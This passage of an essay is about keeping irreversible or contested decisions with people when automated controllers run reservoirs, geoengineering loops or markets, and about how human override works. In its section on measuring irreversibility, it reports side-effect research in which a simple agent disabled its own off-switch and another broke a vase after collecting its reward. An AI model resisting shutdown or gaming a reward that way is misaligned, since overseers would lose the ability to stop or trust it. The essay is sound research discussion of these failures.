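One premise is about accountability. If a controller overheats an office, someone can turn the heating down and apologise. If it destroys something for good, people can only demand that somebody explain the decision and bear the consequences. They can dismiss an official, vote out a council or sue a company, but these penalties would mean little to a controller. However, the premise only requires that someone answer for each decision, and that person doesn't have to be the one who makes it. The reservoir's owner could accept full responsibility for whatever the controller does, as owners of dangerous machinery already do.

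Consent is a stronger reason to keep irreversible decisions for people. People who lose an ordinary vote can put up with the result partly because they may win the next one. Draining the only wetland in the valley takes that chance away from them and from people not yet born. It is therefore more important that those affected have a say beforehand, through a process they recognise as legitimate. As with the level of the lake, an accurate model of their wishes doesn't give them that say.

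Another premise concerns *correlated error*, or many mistakes with the same cause. Suppose a hundred wetlands each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly drained. On average one is lost, whoever decides. If a hundred local councils decide separately and their mistakes are independent, the chance of losing ten or more wetlands is less than one in a million. If a hundred copies of one controller decide, and a shared flaw makes them all err together, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing every wetland. The difference matters because birds from surviving wetlands can recolonise one that people later restore, but not if every wetland is gone.

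This premise is the weakest of the three. Councils copy one another and hire the same consultants, so their errors are correlated too. Using several different controllers, or allowing only a few wetlands to change at once, could also address the problem, so the premise supports variety and delay at least as much as it supports human judgement.

The main objection is that a better-calibrated machine should decide. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if events to which it assigns a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. If people wrongly drain 5 valuable wetlands in every 100 and a machine wrongly drains only 1, keeping the decision with people means losing four more irreplaceable wetlands. Anyone who worries about irreversible loss should take this objection seriously, and I don't think doubting that machines can forecast well answers it.

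A better answer is that the wetland calculation combines a forecast with a value judgement. The 30 per cent is a forecast, and people should take it from whoever forecasts best. The wetland's value of 30 units is partly a judgement about how much birds and flood protection matter compared with crops. If people value the wetland at 40 instead, the same forecast makes draining it now worth −2, and the calculation no longer favours draining. Calibration does not show whether 30 or 40 is right. Calibration is also hard to check for rare events. A machine that has made no mistakes in 100 comparable cases could still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent, and an unprecedented decision has no comparable cases to check.

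The argument for leaving irreversible decisions to people fails when there is no time for a human decision, as in the last minutes of a flood. It is also weak for frequent, similar decisions on which everyone's values agree. In those cases, people can decide once, in advance, and let the controller apply their decision. When the possible loss is rare and lasting and there is time to deliberate, people can use the machine's forecast and still make the decision themselves.

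### How a system can recognise an irreversible action

A controller can refer a decision to people only if something identifies it as irreversible before the controller acts. The simplest way to identify these decisions is with a fixed list. For the reservoir, the list might include any release above 150 cubic metres a second, any release below 10, and any fall in the lake that would expose spawning beds.

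Researchers have also tried to measure irreversibility without a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making conditions of the world harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here R(x, s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from x to s. Suppose a wetland can be wet, damp or dry, and the controller can reach all three states while it is wet. If draining it leaves only the dry state reachable, the reductions in reachability for wet, damp and dry are 1, 1 and 0, and the penalty is their average, 0.67. Letting the wetland become damp adds no penalty if the controller can easily wet it again.

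The baseline caused much of the trouble. If it is the starting state, the agent tries to prevent every irreversible change, including ones that people want. In one simulation, such an agent took a dish of sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase may break it after collecting the reward, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems but misses delayed effects, so Krakovna and colleagues added a simulation of what would follow each choice.

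*Attainable utility preservation* counts goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over the extra goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

Even random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough to stop an agent from permanently pushing a crate into a corner. The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve these goals, so the agent has less reason to resist being switched off. But the simplest version still disabled its off-switch in a test, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown would have come later.

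*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects, more fundamentally, that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A reservoir controller that can only move gates loses no options when the last fish dies. Designers could add goals that involve fish, but they would then be writing a list again.

A third method learns from the order of events. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a program to put randomly chosen events in chronological order. If one event always comes before another, the steps between them are probably irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists several weaknesses of this approach. It learns from the agent's own history, which may contain few returns to earlier states, and it looks only within a fixed window of time. It also applies one threshold to every situation and cannot undo a bad step. The paper's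 replacement method counts how often the agent returns to a state within a set number of steps, and restores the previous state if an action looks bad. In a simple cliff-walking game, this method reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent. Outside a simulation, though, nobody can restore a river to its state a moment earlier, and a controller cannot safely learn by trial and error that extinction is permanent.

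These early measures came mostly from tiny simulated worlds. Later tests on AI agents have gone back to lists, with mixed results. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks any action for which its program can't find a good enough way back, using relations that a person has written down for each tool. In simulated customer service tests with six AI models in three industries, the average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the strongest models often did worse, and in retail two of them lost more than 0.2. The score measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the test mainly shows how much the caution hinders task completion.

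Waghmare and Sufi sort 536 software tools into five classes by how irreversible their actions are, and any tool not on their list goes into the most irreversible class. They replayed recorded runs in which an attacker had misled an agent. Their system would have asked for approval in all 29 runs where they could identify the harmful action, while a simple rule that separates reading from writing would have asked in 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have made 1,904 requests and the simple rule 1,895. But all 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, which has little to do with whether anyone could undo the action. Agreeing on the classes was harder than applying them. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 ratings with an AI's help, matching the original class for only 75 and choosing a higher one for 67.

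For a reservoir or a heating plant, I think a fixed list is the best starting point, because the machinery can do only a few things and people can inspect every entry. Sending unknown actions to a person is a sensible default if the system can hold a safe setting while it waits. The reachability measures could help engineers find entries they have missed. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a learning agent uses a reversibility classifier to judge whether it is already stuck. That is useful for a robot that a person can pick up and reset, but in a wetland it would detect irreversible damage only after the damage was done.

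### Small steps that add up

A list of irreversible actions can miss an irreversible result, because each action may be easy to undo on its own. Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2018), in *How does knowledge infrastructure mobilization influence the safe operating space*, study a model of a harvested population that cannot survive below a minimum size:

rate of change of x = r(K − x)(x − α) − e × x

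Here x is the population, K is the most the habitat can hold, α is the level below which the population dies out, r sets the speed of growth, and e is the rate at which people remove animals. Suppose the river below the invented reservoir can hold 10,000 fish, and the population dies out below 2,000 and can grow by at most 800 a year. The gates strand some fish each time the flow drops, and the operators let these losses rise slowly to generate more electricity.

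| Yearly loss rate from stranding | Where the population settles |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 10,000 |
| 5 per cent | 8,700 |
| 10 per cent | 7,200 |
| 15 per cent | 5,000 |
| 16 per cent | Nowhere: it falls from 5,000 to 2,000 in about 47 years |

The last increase is no bigger than the ones before it, and for about 28 years the operators could reverse it by going back to 15 per cent. After that the population is below 4,000, and they would have to cut losses below 15 per cent. Below 2,000, the fish die out even if the stranding stops. No single gate movement causes this, so a system that judges each movement separately would approve them all.

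The measures described above do not capture loss that builds up over many actions. Kang and colleagues give a sequence of actions the score of its weakest step, so a thousand steps that each score 0.9 also score 0.9 together. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment uses the population left by earlier actions as the baseline, so no single comparison shows the total loss.

The practical remedy is to keep a running total and require a human decision well before the point of no return, for instance when the population first falls below 6,000. The margin has to allow for delay. Mathias and colleagues show that harvesting responds slowly to regulation, so a population can collapse even after managers tighten the rules.

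### Solar geoengineering

*Solar geoengineering* means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most discussed method is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, in which aircraft would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reflecting about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight would offset the warming from greenhouse gases added since 1850. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) notes that the world has not decided whether to use the technology. Both papers come from Stardust, a company that is developing such a system and so has a stake in its acceptance.

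Stratospheric aerosol injection, if anyone used it, would probably be an environmental loop. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) describes a version in which satellites measure temperatures and the haze of particles, and an algorithm adjusts the injections. Climate researchers already simulate such loops. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) simulated a controller that changes the injections once a year to hold the global temperature at a target. People could easily review a yearly adjustment, unlike the adjustments on a power grid, which happen too fast to supervise.

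The evidence also arrives slowly. Petchetti and Visioni asked how long it would take to tell, from climate data alone, which of five injection strategies was running. All five aimed for 1.0°C above pre-industrial temperatures but injected at different latitudes, with different effects on regional climates. A statistical classifier could tell them apart reliably only 8 to 14 years after the start. Using global temperature alone, it was right at most 40 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing, because every controller held global temperature at the same target.

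The study used one climate model with three runs of each strategy, and it tested whether data could identify a strategy, not whether they could reveal harm. Earlier work that the paper cites could distinguish uncoordinated injections at single latitudes within about two years. Still, a country that suspects that the programme is reducing its rainfall might wait a decade for good evidence, while the one variable that the loop controls appears to be exactly on target.

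By then it would be harder to stop, because the particles hide warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. Waxman and colleagues want a system whose cooling effect falls to about 37 per cent within a year of the last injection and becomes negligible after about five. The hidden warming would then return much faster than it built up, which is known as *termination shock*. To avoid this, they also require operators to be able to phase the system out over years to a decade.

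A rough calculation shows how the problem grows. Suppose that the programme begins in 2035, when the world is 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and brings that down to 1.0°C. Greenhouse gases would otherwise add another 0.25°C a decade. The loop is then hiding 0.75°C of warming in 2045 and 1.25°C in 2065. Phasing it out over ten years from 2065 would release 0.125°C a year on top of the underlying 0.025°C, so the world would warm six times as fast as it would have without the programme. To keep the warming to twice the underlying rate, the phase-out would have to take 50 years. (This ignores the time the oceans take to warm, which would soften the change, and assumes that nobody has cut emissions or removed carbon dioxide in the meantime.)

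Together, the yearly adjustments commit later generations to keep injecting for decades or face rapid warming, even though each one looks reversible, as each movement of the reservoir's gates did. Starting a loop that people cannot safely stop is therefore an irreversible decision. Waxman and colleagues propose beginning with pilot phases that produce very little cooling, which people could end without a shock. The critical decision would then be whether to go beyond the pilot phases.

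The option-value argument implies that people should learn as much as possible before that point. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out three phases of research before any monitored cooling, with gates between them. Run one after another, the phases would take 10 to 22 years and cost roughly 0.4 to 1.4 billion dollars. The roadmap estimates that the last phase would reduce uncertainty about the particles' cooling effect by about 66 per cent. The effects on regional climates are harder to learn in advance because, as Waxman and colleagues acknowledge, no experiment too small to affect the climate can measure them. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) describes climate models as a way to study those effects without the risks of outdoor experiments, but a model can't fully replace a real-world test.

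Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD describes two irreversibilities in climate policy: people can't recover the money they spend on acting, and they can't reverse the warming that happens while they wait. Traeger lists ice sheets, coral reefs and the Amazon among the things that warming could destroy. In the wetland example, waiting left everything as it was and cost only 2. Here, a reef might die during ten years of research, and the harm from the delay could outweigh what people learn. Option value therefore doesn't settle whether to start, but it does favour quick research and emissions cuts. Emissions cuts reduce both the damage from waiting and the warming that a sudden stop would release.

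Consent is at least as difficult. Injection at the equator tends to cool the tropics too much and the poles too little, and other strategies distribute the effects differently, so choosing a strategy means choosing whose climate to favour. No existing body clearly has the standing to make that choice for everyone. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, warns that governance is lagging while states and companies look for a strategic edge. A researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) thinks rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature, but that would still leave the powerful states and companies Lazard describes. A controller could reasonably choose each year's injections, but people would have to decide whether to begin, which temperature and regional effects to aim for, and how to end the programme. They are also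 responsible if they decide not to begin, so they need to give reasons for waiting and set a date to review the decision.

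## Slow deliberation as part of the design

Setting a date to review a decision gives people time to deliberate, but they can waste it. If a proposal to change a lake's level sits in an inbox for a month, the people around the lake have delayed the decision without deliberating.

### Delay without thought

*Latency* is the delay between a request and a response, whatever the cause. People easily mistake it for thought. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI model that began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The software deliberately held the answers back, but participants often took a delay as a sign of deliberation. Those with the 2-second delay rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those with longer delays did. People might likewise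 think a reservoir controller was prudent just because it paused before each gate movement.

Indecision also takes time, but it may never lead to a decision. A waiting period ends whether or not anyone has done anything during it. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) compared waiting with thinking in an experiment on essay writing. One group could ask an AI to write text for them only after drafting a position and a supporting argument. A second group got the same access at times copied from members of the first group, regardless of how much they had written. Access opened for 60 people in the second group before they finished. At that point, 38 of them had not yet drafted a position and an argument, including 16 who had written nothing.

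Afterwards, everyone checked eight AI-written passages for errors. The people who had to write first finished faster than the people who had only waited, with similar accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the researchers recruited the second group separately and 34 of its 94 members never got the access. But relying on a notice period is risky because it can run out before anyone has started thinking, as the 16 empty drafts suggest.

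### Why some decisions need time

The argument for building slow decisions into a fast system runs as follows:

1. People disagree about the goals for surroundings they share.
2. Settling a disagreement fairly takes time.
3. A loop that acts in the meantime changes the facts that people are arguing about.
4. So some decisions need time that a faster machine cannot shorten.

The argument applies only where people disagree about goals, as at the hypothetical reservoir, where the farmers want the lake at 98 m and the town wants it at 96 m. There is no such disagreement in a room with one occupant, and everyone in the valley agrees that the dam should not overflow. Most of what a controller does each day is similarly uncontested, so the argument does not cover it.

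A fair settlement takes time because the people affected have to hear about the proposal, work out what it would do to them, discuss it, object and get an answer. It is much less clear how much time they need. A town can vote in an evening, and even a ten-year inquiry can ignore half the people in the valley. If people have already agreed whether to protect the dam or the town first in a flood, they don't need to debate it again when the flood comes.

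The claim about changing facts is only sometimes true. Suppose the controller starts holding the lake at 98 m during the debate, and the farmers plant thirstier crops. By summer, lowering the lake would ruin a harvest, which it would not have done when the debate began. A one-week trial in winter would not have this effect, and people might learn something from it. Keeping the old level changes facts too, because a town that feels safe below a low lake may build houses nearer the river. The claim supports limiting what the loop may do during a debate, but not stopping everything.

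It is still true, more narrowly, that people need some time to deliberate before a contested goal that affects them takes lasting effect. A faster controller does not reduce the time they need.

### A fast loop inside slow bounds

A designer can provide that time without slowing the controller. The controller acts freely within set bounds, which people can change through a slower process, and a safe interim rule applies until they do. At the reservoir, the controller would choose a release every minute, between 10 and 150 cubic metres per second, and keep the lake at or below a ceiling. A valley council would set the ceiling after notice and a hearing.

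Any interim ceiling favours one side, so the council needs a way to choose it. One reasonable test is how quickly the losing side could recover. If the interim ceiling is 96 m and the farmers win, the normal inflow refills the lake to 98 m in about 37 hours, with 10 cubic metres a second still going to the fish. In a drought with an inflow of 12 cubic metres a second, refilling takes 23 days. If the interim ceiling is 98 m and a storm is coming, the controller can lower the lake to 96 m in about 10 hours without flooding the town. The lower ceiling is therefore a precaution that can be reversed quickly in ordinary weather. In a drought the higher one may be better, provided forecasts give more than 10 hours' warning.

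A *notice period* is the time between announcing a change and applying it. It should be long enough for people to finish the slowest thing they must do in response, which may take months for a farmer choosing crops. In practice it can be much shorter. On 14 May 2026 the US energy regulator FERC approved a temporary change to the water that a hydropower project sends into California's Russian River. According to the *Russian River Weekly Update 5/18/26* (2026) from RRFC, a local water district, the change took effect the next day. The flow would stay at 25 cubic feet a second instead of rising to 75, and could then vary between 5 and 25 depending on storage forecasts and water temperature. This is a good example of quick adjustment within fixed bounds, but a farmer who learned of the change from the order had one day to prepare.

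A limit on how often goals may change gives the lake time to refill, which it could never do if the council switched the ceiling between 96 and 98 m every day. It also stops a group that lost the vote from reopening the question every week until everyone else stops attending. The limit needs an emergency exception, preferably one that allows only more caution and expires after a few days.

An *expiry date* ends a rule unless someone renews it, so those who want to keep the rule must make the case for it. The rule must also specify what applies after it expires, or the controller will have no goal. RRFC's *Current Russian River and Lake Mendocino Operations* records that Sonoma Water, which supplies much of the same region, asked California's water board again in 2026 for the temporary changes to the river's rules that the board had approved in 2025. A permanent rule needs a *scheduled review*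 instead, because otherwise it can remain in force through neglect.

### How Lake Mendocino got new flood rules

The flood rules for Lake Mendocino, in that region, went unchanged for 66 years. The US Army Corps of Engineers finished Coyote Valley Dam, which forms the lake, in 1959. The dam's operating manual required operators to release water after a storm to make room for the next one, whatever the forecast. *Forecast-informed reservoir operations* let them keep some of that water when forecasts show it is safe.

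| Date | Step at Lake Mendocino |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Researchers and public agencies begin work on the method |
| July 2017 | Preliminary assessment |
| Water year 2019 | Temporary departure from the manual, in a fairly wet year |
| Water year 2020 | Another, in the third driest year of a 127-year record |
| December 2020 | Final assessment |
| Water years 2021 to 2026 | Further temporary departures |
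| 22 October 2025 | Officials sign the revised manual |

*FIRO 2016*, an early description of the project, sets out a plan to assess a narrow question, whether departures from the manual could improve water supply while keeping flood risk down. The committee in charge included the Corps, Sonoma Water, state and federal agencies and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. It first tested the method on past forecasts and storms, and the Corps then let operators try it on the real lake. The revised manual allows up to 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) of extra water in the space reserved for floods. RRFC describes this permission as based on five-day streamflow forecasts, with the Corps's operators keeping full control.

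Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports 19 per cent extra storage in the dry year of 2020. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from CW3E, the research centre at Scripps that helped to develop the method, reports about 54,500 acre-feet of additional water between 2017 and March 2026. These substantial gains are reported by the project's own partners. The trials also provide better evidence about water supply than about rare floods, because a flood that occurs on average once in 100 years has only about a 7 per cent chance of occurring in the seven water years between the first approved departure and the new manual.

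The change took eleven years, a long time for something that worked in its first trials. Temporary departures from the manual gave the valley much of the benefit of the extra water while the review went on. At nearby Lake Sonoma, where trials began in 2023, Sonoma Water reports 8 per cent more storage and aims to update the manual by 2030. The committees had to act first in order to learn, because the forecasts could only be tested in real winters. They could do this safely because each departure was limited in size and had an end date.

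### When a review is worth the delay

A review pays for itself if it prevents more harm than the delay causes:

(chance of a wrong goal without review − chance with review) × cost of a wrong goal > days of review × cost of each day's delay

Suppose a three-day review cuts the chance of a wrong goal from 20 to 5 per cent, and a wrong goal causes a loss of 100 units. The review then reduces the expected loss by 0.15 × 100 = 15 units.

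| Cost of each day's delay | Cost of three days | Net result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Gain of 9 |
| 5 | 15 | Breaks even |
| 6 | 18 | Loss of 3 |

A shorter review can still be worthwhile when a full one makes a net loss, because the early part often catches the worst mistakes. Suppose the chance of a wrong goal falls from 20 to 12 per cent on the first day, to 8 on the second and to 5 on the third, so the three days gain 8, 4 and 3. If each day of delay loses 6, only the first day is worthwhile, with a net gain of 2, whereas all three are worthwhile if each day loses 2.

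A good interim rule reduces the harm from delay, which made Lake Mendocino's long review possible. Review is worth less when a wrong goal can be corrected later, and more when the harm is irreversible, in which case waiting also has option value. The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people. If the town bears the flood risk while the farmers bear the delay, a positive total will not satisfy the farmers. Nobody knows the 20 and the 5 per cent exactly, so the calculation is most useful for finding which estimate would have to be wrong to change the answer.

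### Circuit breakers in stock markets

Stock exchanges have used built-in pauses for decades. A *circuit breaker* halts trading when share prices fall by a set amount. The United States adopted one in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in a day. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020) quotes the official purpose of these halts, which includes an "enhanced opportunity to assess information". A halt gives traders time to do this but doesn't ensure that they will.

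| Fall in the main index | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 7 per cent: 15-minute halt | 8 per cent: 20-minute halt, then a 10-minute auction |
| Second threshold | 13 per cent: 15-minute halt | 15 per cent: the same again |
| Third threshold | 20 per cent: closed for the day | 20 per cent: closed for the day |

Before 2020 the American circuit breaker had tripped only once, in 1997. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it tripped four times in ten days. On three of those days, prices stayed near the 7 per cent mark for most of the rest of the session, according to a New York Stock Exchange account that Kodres cites in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*. On 16 March they went on to fall almost twice as far.

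Economists disagree about whether the threat of a trading halt hastens selling. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that it does. In their model, investors fear being unable to sell during the halt, so they sell beforehand, and prices must drop further to attract buyers. That brings the halt closer and makes more people sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the team also examined trades in share-index futures from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose as the market neared the threshold, and rose faster at the end. This fits the model, although whatever bad news was pushing prices down may also have made them more volatile.

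WFE, the exchanges' own federation, found the opposite in the March 2020 data. Traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility right after trading reopened, but also more buying of the hardest-hit shares. Four halts in ten days, all during one crisis, are too few to settle the question.

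Badly placed thresholds seem to cause trouble. China set its first threshold at 5 per cent in January 2016, and the breaker tripped on two of its first four days before regulators abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. South Korea halted trading on 28 July 2026 (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026), again the next day in the eighth halt of the year (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026), and again on 6 November (The Korea Herald, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). Im (2026), in *Do Korea's sidecars still work?*, describes growing doubts about the country's five-minute pauses. Repeated halts are weak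 evidence of failure, however, because the falls in price may have been justified, and the designers of the American breaker never expected a pause to change the direction of the market.

Little of this applies directly to a reservoir. An operator can't stop a river the way an exchange can stop trading. If 300 cubic metres a second flow in and the operator holds the release at 40 for 15 minutes, the lake rises by 12 cm. A pause in a physical system must therefore switch the machinery to a safe interim rule instead of holding it still. The magnet effect doesn't apply to water either, since being near a limit doesn't make a lake rise faster. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) treats the breaker as a remedy for a run, in which people's reactions to one another drive the fall. Something similar could happen among the farmers. If they know that pumping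 must stop when the lake drops to 96.5 m, they may hurry to fill their tanks and bring the lake down to that level sooner.

Some of the advice on designing trading halts applies more readily to physical systems. According to Vereckey, Chen recommends setting the threshold well outside normal fluctuations and checking for direct signs of malfunction as well as watching the price. A reservoir's operators could likewise pause a controller when its sensors disagree, even if the water level looks normal. Kodres points out that a halt gives the exchanges' systems time to catch up. A pause would also help grid operators whose simulations have gone out of date after a burst of switching. Kodres also notes that traders barred from one market move to another, so related markets have to halt together. Dams on the same river have a similar problem, because the water one dam holds back or releases changes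 how much the next has to manage.

### Experiments on time pressure and AI advice

Experiments on individuals give better evidence about what people do with extra time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people conflicting documents about a civic decision and either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned recommendation. Depending on their group, they could use an AI chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

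| Access to the AI | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third only | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the AI from the start. With 30 minutes, those who began on their own tended to do better, though the differences between individual groups were not statistically significant. The extra time raised scores by 3 to 4 points for people who began alone and by about 1 point for people who began with the AI. With 30 minutes, people who got the AI late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Newer models are far better than GPT-4o, the chatbot used here, so the 10-minute advantage might well be larger today, but a better model wouldn't necessarily help people who stop thinking once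 they have its answer.

Time pressure also makes people rely more on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, the weight participants gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry. The effect is modest, and the comparison included only 28 people.

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as committing to a judgement before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, report a trial with 199 people in which three such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing also made people rely less on correct advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly found that people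 who took longer were better at rejecting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that reduce overreliance most are often the ones users find most frustrating.

Designs that force people to think can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. In that study, three such designs did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

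The participants in these experiments worked alone at a screen, usually for less than an hour, and none of them had to live with the outcome. The findings therefore apply more to the order in which people get advice than to the length of a public debate. An operator with 11 minutes to save the dam should probably see the AI's recommendation at once. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites earlier work in which people under time pressure decided faster, with similar accuracy, when they got the advice first. Council members with a month to set the ceiling would do better to write down their own views first and then use the AI to find what they have missed.

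### Harmful delay, obstruction and faster deliberation

The essay *When deliberation meets reality* argues against slow deliberation because people under pressure abandon careful methods that take too long, and because a slow decision may rest on conditions that have since changed. Even a fair procedure does not help people who die before it finishes. After Hurricane Katrina, Walmart's managers were told to decide for themselves, and they got trucks of water and food into New Orleans two days before the government did.

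This argument is decisive for a storm, which is a reason to settle the flood rules beforehand. It has less force against slow decisions about goals. The essay accepts that deliberation works in stable settings such as infrastructure planning, where an analysis can stay valid for months or years. Setting a lake's maximum level is usually a decision of this kind.

The essay's complaint about obstruction is harder to answer. Asking a question takes far less work than answering it properly, so opponents of a change can keep demanding more research. Delay also favours whoever benefits from the existing rule. If the lake already stands at 98 m, every month of review gives the farmers another month of irrigation. It helps to set a fixed end date, when the council must decide on the evidence it has. Trying out the new rule during the review, as at Lake Mendocino, removes much of the reward for stalling.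 However, a trial can harm people before they have had a hearing, so it should be small and easy to reverse.

Reviews can also become a formality. If the council approves every proposal unchanged, the chance of a wrong goal stays at 20 per cent and the review delays the valley's decisions without any benefit. People can check for this by counting how many proposals the council changes or rejects. A review that cuts the chance from 20 to 5 per cent should stop or correct about 7 or 8 proposals in every 50. If it has changed none, either the proposals were better than expected or the council is not reading them.

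AI could make parts of a review much faster. The essay calls for tools that "compress months of analysis into minutes" and leave a record that others can inspect. GridOptions, an early example in power-grid control rooms, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and lets them choose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes such tools as still at an early stage of development.

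| Part of a review | Could AI shorten it? | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a proposal against past storms | Yes, greatly | The quality of the records and models |
| Summarising objections and drafting compromises | Yes | Checking that the summaries are fair |
| Letting people hear of a proposal and discuss it | Somewhat | Their jobs, families and need to consult one another |
| Seeing how the fish respond | Very little | The breeding season |
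| Trying a rule in wet and dry winters | No | The weather |

Better simulation could reduce the number of real winters a committee wants to see, but it could not have made the dry year that tested Lake Mendocino's rule come sooner. A program also could not debate and decide for the people of the valley.

Faster analysis would still change the break-even calculation. Suppose each day of delay loses 6 and a three-day review has a net loss of 3. If AI let the council do the same work in one day, with the same fall in the chance of a wrong goal, the review would have a net gain of 9. When delay does little harm, the council could instead keep the three days and use them for more rounds of questions, which are the main source of good decisions according to the essay.

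## Override: stopping or replacing the automatic control

Even when people have deliberated carefully, an automatic controller can break down during a storm or meet conditions that nobody planned for. An override is a human command that takes precedence over the controller, and it lets people act when this happens. Something else must then control the machinery, and choosing that replacement is often harder than installing the override switch.

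### Four kinds of override

The word covers at least four actions, which leave different amounts of the automatic control running.

| Kind of override | At the invented reservoir | What the controller still does |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The operator halts the gate motors | Nothing |
| Vetoing one action | The operator blocks a planned release | Plans the next release |
| Changing a setpoint | The operator lowers the target level from 98 m to 97 m | Chooses every release |
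| Taking manual control | The operator sets the release at 120 cubic metres a second | At most, enforces the protective limits |

A veto suits rare actions that can wait, such as a large release that the controller plans hours ahead. It works badly for routine ones, because the controller may propose almost the same release a minute later. Changing a setpoint helps only if the controller and its sensors are working. If the level sensor reads 1 m too low, a setpoint of 97 m will hold the lake at 98 m.

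Manual control gives people the most power but also the most work. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) propose fourteen rules for designing machines that work with people. Two of these are that users must be able to take full control and that they need enough time to do so, since overloaded people "will be held responsible for automated actions they cannot possibly control". The rules draw on 120 articles and comments from 21 practitioners, but Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that the rules still need testing in practice.

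### How fast is an instant override?

An override is *instant* if almost no time passes between the command and its effect. That interval does not include the time people take to notice a fault, diagnose it and decide what to do, which is usually longer.

Suppose a fault fully opens the reservoir's gates, releasing 50 cubic metres a second more than the town can take. If the controller reads human commands once per cycle, a command may wait up to a minute. A separately wired switch could act within about a second. The faster switch would spare the town up to 3,000 cubic metres of flood water, but an operator who noticed the fault five minutes sooner would spare it 15,000. In both cases, the flow would take another six minutes to drop at the town.

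### From the command to the return

The operator first has to give the command. The European Union's machinery regulation requires controls that people can use "without hesitation or loss of time". A control whose effect could be hazardous must also respond only to a deliberate action.

The operator's command must then take precedence over the controller's. If a gate motor follows the latest command from either one, the controller will undo the operator's command within a minute. In 1994 the pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 tried to continue a landing while the autopilot was in a mode for aborting one, in which it ignored manual control. The pilots and the autopilot worked against each other until the aircraft stalled and crashed. Engineers later reprogrammed the autopilot so that it would never ignore a manual override. Jalaeian and colleagues give the Boeing 737 Max as another case.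 Its automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control, and 346 people died in two crashes.

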